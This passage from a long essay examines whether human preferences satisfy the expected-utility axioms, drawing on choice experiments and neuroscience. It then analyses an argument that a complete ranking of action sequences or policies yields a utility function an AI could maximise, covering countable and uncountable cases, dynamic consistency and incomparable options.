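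One participant in the study wrote afterwards that the choices that broke the rule were the ones she had found hardest, and that she had ended up changing them all to follow the rule. She may have been correcting mistakes. She may also have had hardly any preference between the options and been glad to have a rule to follow, in which case she formed a new preference by applying the rule rather than discovering one she already had.

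The contradictions that people left alone are just as ambiguous, because some participants may have been tired. Another version of the experiment charged people a dollar to choose for themselves and gave them more contradictions to deal with. They left alone 33 per cent of the first ones and 65 per cent of the last ones.

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data for each axiom separately, asking whether people were more likely to revise their choices in favour of the axiom than in favour of its opposite. They found a robust difference for transitivity and for a rule about menus, discussed below, but not for independence or the other three axioms. They suspect that people fail to see violations of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out. If so, violations of independence could still be mistakes, but that claim would no longer rest on people's own verdicts.

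### Giving people a reason to break the axioms

Critics of the Ohio experiment argued that it made the axioms look too good. Next to rules that are obviously absurd, any sensible rule looks attractive, and nothing on the screen suggested why anyone might want to break it. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, therefore dropped the absurd rules, called the axioms "choice assistants", and set out the lotteries so that people could see what they would miss by choosing one over the other. One of their questions looks like this:

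| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20 per cent chance of €30. The first gives a 42 per cent chance of €9 and the second only a 38 per cent chance, so anyone who looks only at prizes and probabilities should take the first. But in the last column, the first lottery pays nothing and the second pays €30. Someone who wants to avoid regretting that outcome has a reason to take the second.

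The experiment also let participants revise all their answers about an axiom together, whether or not they had broken it. The researchers counted a violation as a mistake if the participant ended up accepting the axiom and obeying it, and as intentional if she ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. Of 948 participant-axiom pairs, 59 per cent involved no violation and about 25 per cent were clearly either mistaken or intentional violations. Roughly 70 per cent of these clear cases were intentional. The researchers could also classify about half of the 237 participants, and 52 per cent of those broke at least one axiom intentionally and none by mistake.

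Only 40 per cent of the participants initially accepted branch independence, the rule that a prize two lotteries offer with the same probability should not affect which of them you prefer. This is the part of independence that the Allais choices break. In Ohio, 82 per cent had accepted a version of the rule.

Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries that would tempt people to avoid regret, so their 70 per cent figure doesn't show how often people break axioms intentionally in ordinary life. But the Ohio experiment was also biased, because it gave people no reason to reject the axioms. People in Ohio mostly wanted to restore transitivity, yet in the German experiment even violations of transitivity were intentional significantly more often than they were mistakes. How people judge their own choices apparently depends on how the experimenter presents the problem, much as the choices themselves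 do.

A defender of utility functions can reply that a woman who avoids regret breaks no axiom. For her, getting nothing after passing up €30 is worse than getting nothing without having had that choice, and the theorem allows her to rank the two outcomes differently. This reply works if the regret is real and she cares about it. But it implies that the mistake was the experimenter's, for misdescribing her options, and it leaves open whether her preferences over the correctly described options obey the axioms.

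Reflection can make choices more consistent. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball asked 596 Cornell University students about imaginary retirement investments, showed them where their answers conflicted with expected utility and let them reconsider. On average, the revised answers agreed better with almost all of the axioms. This could be because the students had utility functions that their first answers reflected imperfectly, or because they resolved each contradiction in some way that seemed reasonable at the time. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to show people their contradictions in different orders and see whether they arrived at the same preferences each time.

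### Whether people miscalculate

Another test is whether people behave the same way when there is no risk. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) asked people to value lotteries and also riskless "mirrors" of them, which were fixed sums of money broken into parts to resemble lotteries. For example, the mirror of a 10 per cent chance of $25 is one tenth of $25, or $2.50, received for certain. Because the amount is certain, a person's attitude to risk can't make it worth more or less to them.

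People valued the lotteries and the mirrors very similarly. They treated lotteries as if small probabilities were larger than they are, and they did the same with mirrors, which have no probabilities. They also showed loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, where they could not lose anything. Participants who made larger errors with the mirrors also tended to show the same patterns more strongly with the lotteries. Valuing the mirror at $4 is a mistake in arithmetic, and Oprea infers that much of the behaviour behind theories such as prospect theory also comes from the difficulty of the task.

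This matters for independence because prospect theory explains the usual Allais choices partly by the weight people give to small probabilities. If people give that weight because they fail to work out what a gamble is worth, a person could choose A and D without any preference that conflicts with the axioms.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and blamed a confusing design. The similarity between lotteries and mirrors came from the 75 per cent of participants who got at least one comprehension question about the instructions wrong. These participants also chose plainly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies. If they mistook mirrors for lotteries, or understood neither, the similar values they gave both would reveal little about how people value lotteries they understand.

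In his *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, Oprea denied that he had rejected prospect theory or proposed to replace it with complexity. He pointed out that the theory describes what people do, and that economists have long been unsure whether it describes their preferences or something else. In a longer response, he complained that some of the criticisms refuted claims he had never made.

Given the critics' main point, the result supports the view that many people who seem to dislike or enjoy risk have misunderstood the question, but not the view that people who understand it have preferences that obey the axioms. Savage certainly understood the Allais questions by the time he changed his answer, and the people who kept theirs after reading his argument may have understood them too. A miscalculation is also an error only relative to what the person was trying to calculate. A mirror that pays $2.50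 is plainly worth $2.50, but the correct value of a lottery depends on how much the person minds the risk, which is what the experimenter wanted to find out.

### The rational agent inside

Many behavioural economists nevertheless try to work out what people would have preferred without these errors. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that this method assumes without proof that a human being is a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants. They say that although psychologists have found plenty of evidence about the shell, economists have assumed the agent exists because their theory requires one.

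A man in a cafeteria might take the cake if it is at the front of the counter and the fruit if the fruit is. An economist who calls this a mistake has to say what the man would take if he made no mistakes. Even with perfect knowledge of both desserts, unlimited powers of reasoning and complete self-control, he might still want whichever he sees first. Reasoning could show him that a dessert's position does not change its taste, but he never thought it did. Nothing in the example implies that he has a ranking of cake and fruit that the layout of the counter has hidden from him.

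Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics whose work was among their targets, replied in *On the Econ within* (2016). An "Econ" is the perfectly rational person of economics textbooks. Hausman held that one can correct mistakes in people's preferences without believing that everyone has an Econ inside them. This seems right for ordinary cases. If you order a dish because you wrongly believe it contains no nuts, your order is a mistake, and we can see this without any theory about the rest of your preferences.

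But correcting mistakes one at a time is not enough for a utility function, because the corrected preferences must also be complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfy independence. Hausman doesn't claim that they will, and he doesn't need to, since he was defending only the practice of correcting preferences. The man in the cafeteria may have no false beliefs left and still have no settled preference between cake and fruit. Anyone who says he must have one is again assuming the inner agent.

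### What the brain supplies

If people did have a utility function, neuroscientists might be able to find it in the brain, and some of their findings look promising. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad (2006) recorded from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, while monkeys chose between different juices in different amounts. They used the choices to work out how much of one juice a monkey valued as highly as a given amount of another. Some neurons fired in proportion to that value, whichever juice it was. Brain imaging studies in humans have found similar results. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher reviewed such studies in *The root of all value* (2012) and concluded that activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracks the value of rewards as different as food and money on a common scale.

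A brain would need a common scale to compare unlike things, so this is good evidence against the idea that people have nothing like utilities. But it doesn't show that the values obey the VNM axioms. A brain that computed one number per lottery but gave small probabilities too much weight would also have a common scale, and a person with that brain would make the Allais choices.

Other research suggests that the brain values things in more than one way. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an AI risk research institute, based a hopeful hypothesis on this in *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (2012). He described three systems. A goal-directed system predicts the results of each action and how good they would be. A habit system repeats what has worked before. A Pavlovian system triggers fixed responses, such as approaching anything that signals food. The systems can disagree. After long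 training, rats keep pressing a lever for food that the experimenter has since taught them to dislike, and pigeons peck at a light that signals food even when each peck cancels the meal.

Muehlhauser suggested that people may break the axioms because all three systems influence their choices. On reflection, we might reject the output of the habit and Pavlovian systems, and the goal-directed system might turn out to contain something like a utility function. This fits the person who eats another handful of crisps while wishing she would stop, but it fits the Allais choices badly. Habit and reflex have little bearing on a written question about millions of dollars, and people who answer it appear to be predicting outcomes and judging how good they would be, which is what the goal-directed system does. If that system also breaks independence, rejecting the output of the other two would not leave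 us with a utility function.

Values may also depend on which options are on offer. Kenway Louie, Mel Khaw and Paul Glimcher (2013) proposed that the brain divides the value of each option by a total that includes the values of the others:

response to option i = vᵢ / (s + v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

where s is a constant. Suppose s is 2 and two options are worth 10 and 8. The responses are 10/20 and 8/20, which differ by 0.10. Add a third option worth 5, and they become 10/25 and 8/25, which differ by only 0.08. If the brain is equally noisy in both cases, the person will pick the worse of the two more often when the third is present. Louie and colleagues reported this effect in monkeys and people, though Sebastian Gluth and colleagues (2020) did not find it when they repeated the human experiment. Even if it is real, it does no harm to the idea of a utility function. The formula starts from fixed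 values and preserves their order, so the menu changes only how often people make errors.

A menu can do worse than that. One screen in Nielsen and Rehbeck's article offers three lotteries:

- Black: a 20 per cent chance of $10
- Grey: a 40 per cent chance of $6
- White: a 20 per cent chance of $7

Someone may choose grey when only black and grey are available, but black when white is there too, even though white is plainly worse than black and hardly anyone wants it. Perhaps black looks good beside white. No fixed set of values yields both choices. Many psychologists explain such results by saying that when people have to choose, they construct their preferences from whatever the question brings to mind rather than looking them up.

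People seem to regard this as a mistake more readily than almost anything else in these experiments. The rule against it, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that if you choose an option from a larger menu, you also choose it from a smaller one that still includes it. When Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had accepted this rule and broken it, they changed their choices to fit it in 78 per cent of cases and gave up the rule in 2 per cent. Bayle and colleagues tested the rule on 451 new participants and confirmed the result, though with smaller effects. So people can construct a preference on the spot and still have standards for which ones to keep. Those standards rule out reversing a preference between black and grey because white is available, but they don't determine which of the two a person should prefer.

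### Whether the idea is useful anyway

A utility function could also be a good model of people even if they don't have one. Two disputes on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, were about this defense. In *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* (Sotala, 2010), Kaj Sotala accepted that some extremely complex utility function could in principle describe a person's preferences. But many other models could too, and he thought this one was misleading because it suits agents with stable preferences, and human preferences aren't stable.

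As an alternative he described decision field theory, a psychological model in which a person's attention moves back and forth between possible events while she decides. Suppose option A pays 200 if one event happens and costs 200 if another does, while option B costs 500 in the first case and pays 500 in the second. Her preference shifts toward A while she thinks about the first event and toward B while she thinks about the second. She chooses once her preference for one option is strong enough. If she is in a hurry, a weaker preference is enough, and she is more likely to choose the option she favoured at the start. The same person, with the same payoffs and probabilities, can therefore choose differently depending on how long she has, which ordinary expected utility does not account for.

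Sotala saw the obvious reply that the violations result from limited computing power. A person who could calculate everything precisely might act as expected utility theory requires, and perhaps her utility function is what would remain without those limits. Sotala did not try to refute this, and asked only which model is more useful for thinking about people as they are now. He noted that even decision field theory wrongly assumes that people always value the same payoff equally.

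A commenter answered that economists predict behaviour quite well by assuming that people pursue simple goals reasonably competently. For example, people buy less of something when its price rises. Sotala conceded that thinking of humans as having utility functions can sometimes be useful, and said that he should have mentioned this in the post. But he insisted that such a function was a simplified model for certain situations. Another participant called the prediction about prices trivial.

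A stronger objection to using this prediction as evidence is that it can succeed even if shoppers have no utility functions. The economist Gary Becker showed in 1962 that demand for a good would tend to fall as its price rose even if shoppers chose at random among the things they could afford, because they could afford less of it at the higher price. A model can therefore predict a crowd's behavior well without being true of anyone in it.

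In *Against utility functions* (Yuan, 2014), the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan was more concerned with ethics. He wrote that some people who think they know their utility function say bizarre things about what it implies they should do, and he feared that a few might act on those conclusions. He also thought that the VNM theorem was much weaker than it looks, because it implicitly assumes an agent who knows every probability and utility exactly, can calculate with them in time, and makes a single plan at the start for the rest of eternity.

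Commenters replied that these are assumptions about an agent that consults an explicit table of utilities, which the theorem does not require. A single plan also does not prevent anyone from learning, because it can specify what to do after every possible discovery. This is mathematically correct, but one defender of the argument acknowledged that such a plan can require an enormous amount of computation. Suppose you make ten decisions with two options each, and learn the answer to one yes-or-no question between each decision and the next. A full plan must specify a choice for each of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 situations, so there are 2¹⁰²³ plans to compare. Yuan answered that humans do nothing even approximately like this.

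The participants discussed a man who wants a relationship whenever he is single and wants to be single whenever he has one. One doubted that changing preferences made him irrational, since nobody thinks it irrational to want food before dinner and not after it. Another thought that the man always wants both intimacy and freedom, and notices only the one he lacks. On this view his preferences are consistent, but he does not know how to satisfy them, and would stop going back and forth if someone showed him how. Asked how to tell him from a man who likes alternating, the second participant suggested talking to the man in question, because one who likes it would say so calmly, while one who doesn't would sound as if he were trying to convince you.

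This is the method used in the revision experiments, with a more patient experimenter, and it has the same weakness. The conversation might reveal what the man wanted all along, or it might change what he wants. The difference may not matter to an economist who needs to predict what he will do next month, but it matters for Shah's purpose, because maximising a function that predicts the man's mistakes would be as wrong as maximising one fitted to the chess player's blunders.

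## How a ranking of action sequences yields a utility function

Shah does not try to read a utility function off what people choose. He starts from a ranking of everything that they, or an AI acting for them, could do, and builds the function from the ranking. Set out in steps, his argument is:

1. Consider every action sequence, meaning every fixed list of actions from the first step to the last.
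2. There is a complete ranking of these sequences. It compares any two of them, it may contain ties, and it has no cycles.
3. Some sequence is at the top of this ranking, so no other sequence is better.
4. Some function gives better sequences higher numbers and tied sequences equal numbers. A top sequence therefore gets the highest number.
5. Perfectly maximising this function leads to the best sequence, so it is what Shah means by the true utility function.

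Whether such a ranking exists is the subject of the next section. If it does, the rest of the argument is mostly mathematics.

Shah's wording requires slightly less than step 4. He asked only for a function that makes the best sequence optimal, so a function that gives 1 to that sequence and 0 to all the others would qualify. But an AI that narrowly missed the best sequence would then score no better than one that caused a disaster. Shah hoped a near miss would be almost as good as success, so he needs a function that also ranks the other sequences.

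### The proof by counting

If there are finitely many sequences, we can find such a function by counting. Let u(s) be the number of sequences that s is at least as good as, including s itself.

Suppose s is at least as good as t. By transitivity, s is also at least as good as every sequence that t is at least as good as, so u(s) ≥ u(t). If s and t are tied, the same reasoning works in both directions, so u(s) = u(t). If s is strictly better than t, then s is included in the count for u(s) but not in the count for u(t), so u(s) is larger by at least one. By completeness, every pair is either tied or strictly ranked, so u agrees with the ranking on every pair.

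For example, a student has three free evenings before an exam. Each evening she either studies (S) or goes out (G), which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sequences. She would most like to go out on the first evening and study on the other two. Her full ranking gives these numbers:

| Sequence, best first | Sequences it is at least as good as | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GSS | all eight | 8 |
| SGS and SSS, tied | all except GSS | 7 |
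| SSG | SSG, GGS, SGG, GSG, GGG | 5 |
| GGS | GGS, SGG, GSG, GGG | 4 |
| SGG and GSG, tied | SGG, GSG, GGG | 3 |
| GGG | GGG | 1 |

Because of the ties, no sequence gets 6 or 2. Her ranking follows no simple rule, such as "the more study the better", and the proof does not require one.

A cycle in her preferences would make the task impossible. Suppose she preferred GSS to SGS, SGS to SSS, and SSS to GSS. Each of the three would be at least as good as itself, one of the other two, and the five sequences below them, so all three would get 7 even though she is not indifferent between them. No other numbers would work either, because GSS would need a higher number than SGS, SGS a higher number than SSS, and SSS a higher number than GSS.

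A gap in the ranking does less damage. If the student could not compare SSG with GGS, each would get 4, just as if she were indifferent between them. Gorno and Monteiro (2025), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, study functions of this kind, which give equal numbers to options a person is indifferent between and a higher number to an option she strictly prefers. On a finite set, such a function exists unless her preferences contain a cycle with at least one strict preference. An option that maximises the function is unbeaten, meaning that she prefers no other option to it. But there may be several unbeaten options that she cannot compare, and which of them gets chosen then depends on which function is used. Without completeness, Shah could still get a function that leads to an unbeaten sequence, but he could not call that sequence the best.

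### Why violations of independence do not matter here

The proof uses completeness and transitivity but no probabilities. Independence and continuity are conditions on preferences over lotteries, so the Allais choices, which violate independence, don't affect any of the five steps. If the student made those choices, her eight sequences would keep the same numbers.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard made a similar point about histories, the records of an agent's actions and observations. Complete and transitive preferences over histories are enough for a utility function, and he argued that an agent also needs them to act. If its preferences are incomplete, it may have no way to decide between two actions, and if they form a cycle, every action may be worse than some other.

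Hibbard did not think the other two axioms were needed for this. Continuity guarantees a point of indifference, which is of no use to an agent looking for the best action. Independence applies only to lotteries that share a component. If outcomes are whole histories, two different actions can never lead to the same outcome, because the history records which action the agent took. The agent therefore never has to choose between such lotteries. He did warn that an agent that violates these axioms may change its decisions in unintuitive ways as its probabilities change.

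His argument about independence shows that an agent can decide without obeying the axiom, but it does so by making the axiom almost impossible to test. In the Allais questions, tickets 12 to 100 pay a million whether you choose A or B. If "a million after choosing A" and "a million after choosing B" are different outcomes, the two options no longer share an outcome, so no choice between them can be evidence against independence. The counting proof is a better defence of Shah because it works however finely one describes the outcomes.

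Hibbard notes that once the histories have numbers, one can also define preferences over lotteries by taking expected values, and that these preferences will satisfy all four axioms. But this requires numbers that express more than an order, and counting gives only an order.

### Infinitely many sequences

Counting fails if a sequence can be better than infinitely many others, but weights can replace the count if all the sequences can be put in a numbered list. The first sequence on the list gets a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and u(s) is the total weight of the sequences that s is at least as good as. This total never exceeds 1, and a strictly better sequence gets a higher number because its total also includes its own weight. Every complete ranking of a countable set, one whose members can be listed this way, therefore has a utility function. Belavkin (2014),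 in *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information*, treats this as obvious and turns to uncountable sets, where a utility function may not exist.

If a life must end at some point, its possible action sequences form a countable set, even if there is no limit on how long it may last. Endless sequences form an uncountable set, since Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no numbered list can contain every endless sequence of two symbols.

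Suppose an immortal woman does her duty on even-numbered days and enjoys herself on odd-numbered ones. Each day goes either well (1) or badly (0), depending on what she does. To compare two lives, she finds the earliest even-numbered day on which they differ and ranks the life with a 1 on that day higher. If all the even-numbered days match, she compares the odd-numbered days in the same way. This ranking is complete and transitive, but no function can assign real numbers to lives so that better lives always get higher numbers.

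To see why, let e be a pattern of what happens on all the even-numbered days. Among the lives with this pattern, let low(e) be the one in which every odd-numbered day goes badly and high(e) the one in which every odd-numbered day goes well. She prefers high(e), so a utility function would have to leave a gap between u(low(e)) and u(high(e)). If f is a better pattern, even low(f) is better than high(e), because duty comes first, so the gap for f lies entirely above the gap for e. Every pattern therefore needs its own gap, and each gap contains a fraction that no other gap contains. This would require at least as many fractions as patterns, which is impossible because only the fractions fit on a numbered list. Gorno and Monteiro give this proof for pairs of numbers between 0 and 1, ranked by the first number and then by the second.

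Gérard Debreu found the general condition in 1954. A complete ranking has a utility function if and only if there is a countable set Z of options such that, whenever x is strictly better than y, some member z of Z is at least as good as y and no better than x. In the immortal's ranking, only lives with the pattern e lie between low(e) and high(e), so Z would need at least one member for every pattern, and there are too many patterns for a countable set.

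Endless sequences do not always cause this problem. Suppose she ranked lives in plain dictionary order, so that the earliest day on which they differ decides, whether it is odd or even. The lives in which every day from some point on goes badly would then serve as marks, and there are only countably many of those. A formula for the utility is

u = a₁/3 + a₂/9 + a₃/27 + …

where aₙ is 1 if day n goes well and 0 if it goes badly. A good day n adds 1/3ⁿ, while all the later days together can add at most half of that, so the earliest difference always decides. Powers of two would not work. The life 1000… and the life 0111… would both get 1/2, although the first is better.

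The immortal's rule is contrived, but economists have met the same problem with a more natural one. Suppose we rank endless series of generations by how well off each generation is. We want to treat generations equally, so swapping the fortunes of two of them should not change a series' rank. We also want one series to rank above another if some generation is better off and none is worse off. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, 2020) cites a proof by Basu and Mitra (2003) that no real-valued function meets both requirements, even if each generation can be only well off or badly off. Svensson showed in 1980 that complete rankings of this kind exist, but his proof did not produce one, and Lauwers and Zame later showed that nobody can describe one explicitly.

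Relaxing some of these requirements makes a utility function possible. Discounting, which gives each generation a little less weight than the one before, yields a simple formula but no longer treats generations equally. Dubey and colleagues keep equal treatment and weaken the other requirement. Their version requires a series to count as better only when no generation loses and the share of generations that gain approaches 100 per cent in the long run. A function that meets both conditions exists if there are finitely many levels of well-being.

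### Rankings with nothing at the top

A ranking can have a utility function and still have no best sequence. Suppose you will live forever and own a bottle of wine that improves every day. Opening it one day later is always better, and never opening it is worst. The possible sequences are "never open it", "open it on day 1", "open it on day 2" and so on. They fit on a numbered list, and you can give them utilities, such as 1 − 1/n for opening the bottle on day n and −1 for never opening it. But no sequence is best, because whichever day you pick, the next is better. If you keep waiting for this reason, you will never open the bottle, which is the worst sequence.

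A ranking alone does not determine which days are good enough to settle for. With these utilities, opening the bottle on day 100 comes within 0.01 of a limit that no day can exceed. But a utility of n for opening it on day n represents the same ranking, and on that scale there is no upper limit for any day to come close to.

Both problems disappear if the agent has a limited number of steps and finitely many actions at each. The number of sequences is then finite, so counting provides a utility function, and at least one sequence gets the highest number. Someone who chose between two actions every second for eighty years would make about 2.5 billion choices, and the number of possible sequences would have about 760 million digits. A ranking of that many sequences would be impossible to write down, but the proof would still hold.

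Hibbard recommends finite sets for a similar reason. He argues that the universe holds only a finite amount of information, so theories about AI can do without infinite sets and the difficulties they cause. Anyone who expects people or machines to act forever would need a further argument, but the finite case seems enough for an ordinary human life. In that case, the wine's owner should open the bottle on her last day, though she does not know which day that will be.

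### From sequences to policies

An action sequence specifies what to do each day, regardless of what has happened by then. The owner of the wine would do better to wait until her doctor gives her bad news and then open the bottle. A fixed list of actions can't express this plan, because the right day depends on what she learns. She needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every history she might observe.

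There are many more policies than sequences. Suppose the student takes a practice test between one evening and the next, and each test goes either well or badly. A policy, like the full plans in the dispute over Yuan's post, specifies a choice for every situation that could arise. Here there are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 situations, so there are 2⁷ = 128 policies. (Her own earlier actions don't add situations, because the policy and the test results together determine them.) The eight sequences correspond to the eight policies that ignore the test results.

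If the student knew in advance how each test would go whatever she did, she would not need policies, because each policy would lead to one known sequence of actions and the best sequence would be as good as the best policy. Shah's wording fits that case, but for anyone who does not know the future, his premise must be that a complete ranking of policies exists. The rest of his argument does not need to change. Counting gives each of the 128 policies a number from 1 to 128, and at least one policy gets 128.

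The new premise is stronger, because each policy leads to a lottery over histories. To rank "go out on the first evening, then study only if the test goes badly", the student must weigh the chance that a good result was luck. The argument now involves lotteries again, but her preferences still do not have to satisfy independence or continuity. She only needs to be able to compare the policies without her preferences forming a cycle.

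Bjorndahl and Halpern (2023), in *Sequential Language-based Decisions*, study preferences over such plans directly. They describe the plans in a simple language that includes instructions of the form "if … then … else". In one of their examples, you could walk to a café and then call a friend if it is open, or you could call the friend first, walk there and call back if it is closed. They prove that a person acts as if she maximised expected utility, provided that her preferences over these plans are complete and transitive and satisfy a condition called cancellation.

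Suppose you plan to go to the library if it rains, and you think going to the café if it is sunny is at least as good as going to the park. Cancellation requires you to rank the café and the park the same way if your rainy-day plan is the cinema instead, because what you would do in the rain is the same whichever you choose for sunny weather. This is another form of independence, and the Allais choices violate it, with tickets 12 to 100 corresponding to the rain. Bjorndahl and Halpern need cancellation because they want the utility of a plan to be an average over what might happen. Shah doesn't need it as long as he only wants a number for each plan.

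### Wanting to leave the best plan

People carry out policies one step at a time, and someone with Allais preferences may no longer want to follow her chosen policy when she is halfway through it. This cannot happen to an agent that maximises expected utility and learns by updating its probabilities in the standard way. Suppose the agent will learn whether its ticket is among the first eleven and will then have a choice to make if it is. For this agent,

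value of the plan = 0.89 × value if the ticket is 12–100 + 0.11 × value if the ticket is 1–11.

The choice that maximizes the last term also makes the whole plan as good as possible, so the choice the agent plans for that situation is the one it will want to make when the situation arises. Hibbard defines his ideal agent's policy this way, working backwards from the values of possible futures.

Suppose a woman who makes the usual Allais choices, A and D, draws one of 100 tickets. If she draws any of tickets 12 to 100, she gets nothing. If she draws any of tickets 1 to 11, she can either take $1 million or gamble on a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Before the draw, planning to take the million gives her an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, which is C. Planning to gamble gives her a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, which is D. She ranks D higher, so her best plan is to gamble.

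The draw takes place, and her ticket is number 7. She can now have a million for certain. Certainty attracted her to A, so she will probably want to take the money and drop her plan.

If she is unusual and still wants to gamble, we can change the game so that tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million. In this game, planning to take the million amounts to A, and planning to gamble amounts to B. She prefers A, so she plans to take the million, but if she draws one of the first eleven tickets, she wants to gamble. Once she has one of those tickets, her choice is the same in both games. If she ignores what the other tickets would have paid and isn't exactly indifferent, she will want to abandon her plan in one of the games.

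This can cost her money. Suppose someone has already committed her to taking the million in the first game. She would pay a little to switch to the plan to gamble, and after drawing ticket 7 she would pay a little more to switch back, so she would have paid two fees to return to her original commitment.

She can avoid the loss by looking ahead. If she knows that she will take the million when the time comes, she can refuse to pay for a plan to gamble that she won't carry out. She then ends up with C, although she prefers D. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended another response in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute chooser adopts the plan she ranks highest and carries it out because she has adopted it. She would gamble even with ticket 7 in her hand, and so would get D. McClennen argued that people who can do this do better by their own standards than people who must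 plan around their future changes of mind.

The economist Mark Machina had argued in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty* (1989) that such a person need not have changed her mind. If her preferences violate independence, how much she values a prize can depend on what else might have happened, and he saw no reason for this to stop once the other possibilities are gone. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either of them outright. Abigail wins the toss, but Benjamin points out that his mother prefers a coin toss to giving Abigail the treat, and demands another toss. She tells him that he has had his chance. She is consistent, because she takes into account a risk that is already over.

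The usual objection is that risks that did not materialise cannot be a reason for doing anything now. The woman who holds ticket 7 might have a neighbour with the same tastes who chooses between the million and the gamble without first drawing a ticket. The money, the odds and everything that can still happen are the same for both. If the neighbour should take the million, it is hard to see why the woman should refuse it because she might have drawn ticket 60.

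Machina's example does not fully answer this. Because the mother cares about fairness, Abigail winning a fair toss is a different outcome from her mother simply picking her, just as regret changes the outcome in the German experiment. A utility function can therefore rank the fair toss higher. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh likewise point out that, under the VNM axioms alone, an agent's best action may depend on how it reached its present situation. The woman with ticket 7 could say that gambling after a risky draw is also a different outcome from gambling without one, but she would have to explain why she cares about the difference. If her reason is how she would feel after gambling away a million, that is a reason to take the money.

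McClennen's argument faces a related difficulty. Being resolute is useful to the woman before the draw, so she has good reason to commit herself then, for instance by signing a contract to gamble. But after the draw she prefers the million, and the benefit of having had a better plan is in the past. If she gambles anyway, she acts against her preference at the time. If her resolution has changed that preference, she faces no conflict, but her preference between a million and a gamble now depends on an earlier promise to herself. Defenders of resolute choice accept this dependence, while critics regard it as the irrationality that independence was meant to exclude.

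None of this prevents a ranking of policies from having a utility function. The woman can rank D above C and give D the higher number. If a machine maximising this function for her draws ticket 7, it will gamble, even if she begs it to take the million. If it used the ranking she would make after the draw, it would take the money. Both rankings are complete, and counting gives a utility function for each, so Shah must also specify when the ranking is made.

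## Whether a complete ranking of action sequences exists

Shah called the second step of his argument, that a complete ranking of action sequences exists, "very reasonable" without arguing for it. Taken literally, the claim hardly needs an argument, because anybody can rank a finite set of sequences alphabetically. But an AI that maximised the resulting function would be useless. Shah needs a ranking by how good the sequences are. For such a ranking to exist, one of any two lives open to a person must be better than the other, or the two must be exactly equally good, and the comparisons must never form a cycle.

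Von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of expected utility theory, themselves thought it "very dubious" to idealise people as having complete preferences (quoted in Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, *Consequences of comparability*, 2021). In 1962 the game theorist Robert Aumann wrote that completeness, like other axioms of the theory, is inaccurate as a description of real people, but that unlike the others it is also hard to accept as a standard they should meet.

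### Lives that seem impossible to compare

A woman can become a lawyer or a clarinettist. She has looked into both careers thoroughly, and neither seems better to her. If the two careers were equally good, raising the lawyer's salary by $1,000 a year would make law the better choice, but most people do not think it would. So neither career is better, and they are not equally good either.

The philosopher Joseph Raz used these two careers as an example in 1986, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Ruth Chang later named the reasoning the small-improvement argument. Call the legal career A, the same career with the raise A+, and the musical career B. The woman prefers A+ to A, but she neither has a preference between B and either of them nor is indifferent. No utility function can represent this. If B gets the same number as A, then A+ gets a higher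 number than B, but she does not prefer A+ to B. Any other number for B ranks it above or below A, and she has no preference between those two either.

The woman may simply not know which career is better, but Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, gives a case that ignorance is unlikely to explain. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but still not better than the coffee. The question is only how the drinks taste to you, so it is hard to see what you could be ignorant of. Jeff McMahan objected that you may have forgotten how the coffee tasted by the time you drink the tea, and reported that this had happened to him with whiskeys. In response, Chang changed the example to two dresses hanging side by side.

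Whole careers are harder, because nobody has that kind of authority about how forty years as a lawyer would compare with forty years as a musician. Chang's example for such cases is a hiring committee that compares the published work of two philosophers. Its members read everything, argue about it at length and conclude that neither candidate has shown more talent. They take their research to be evidence that neither is better, not a sign that they can't tell. Someone who insists that one must be better, or that the two must be exactly equal, has to explain why careful people make this mistake so regularly.

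Chang also has a version that does not depend on judging any particular pair. A legal career starts out so badly paid that it is worse than the musical one, and its salary rises a dollar at a time until it is better. It seems absurd that a single dollar could take it from worse to better, so at some salary in between it is neither. The two careers can't be exactly equal at that salary, because then fifty cents more would make law better and fifty cents less would make it worse, and these two salaries are only a dollar apart. So none of the usual three comparisons holds.

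Chang's argument looks like the ancient argument that a man with a full head of hair is bald, because a bald man does not stop being bald when he grows one more hair. Chang denies that her argument works this way, but the resemblance suggests another explanation, that "better" may be vague, as "bald" is. For some salaries it would then be neither true nor false that law is the better career. The philosopher John Broome is the best-known defender of this view. It relies only on the vagueness of words, which everybody already accepts, so it needs no special kind of incomparability.

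### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

If the woman is merely ignorant, Shah's premise is true, because there is a single correct ranking that she doesn't know. We may never be able to construct the function, however. If "better" is vague, we can apply a common account of vagueness, on which a sentence is true if it is true however we make its vague words precise. Every way of making "better" precise would put law above music, music above law or the two level, so it is true that a complete ranking exists, even though no particular ranking is the correct one.

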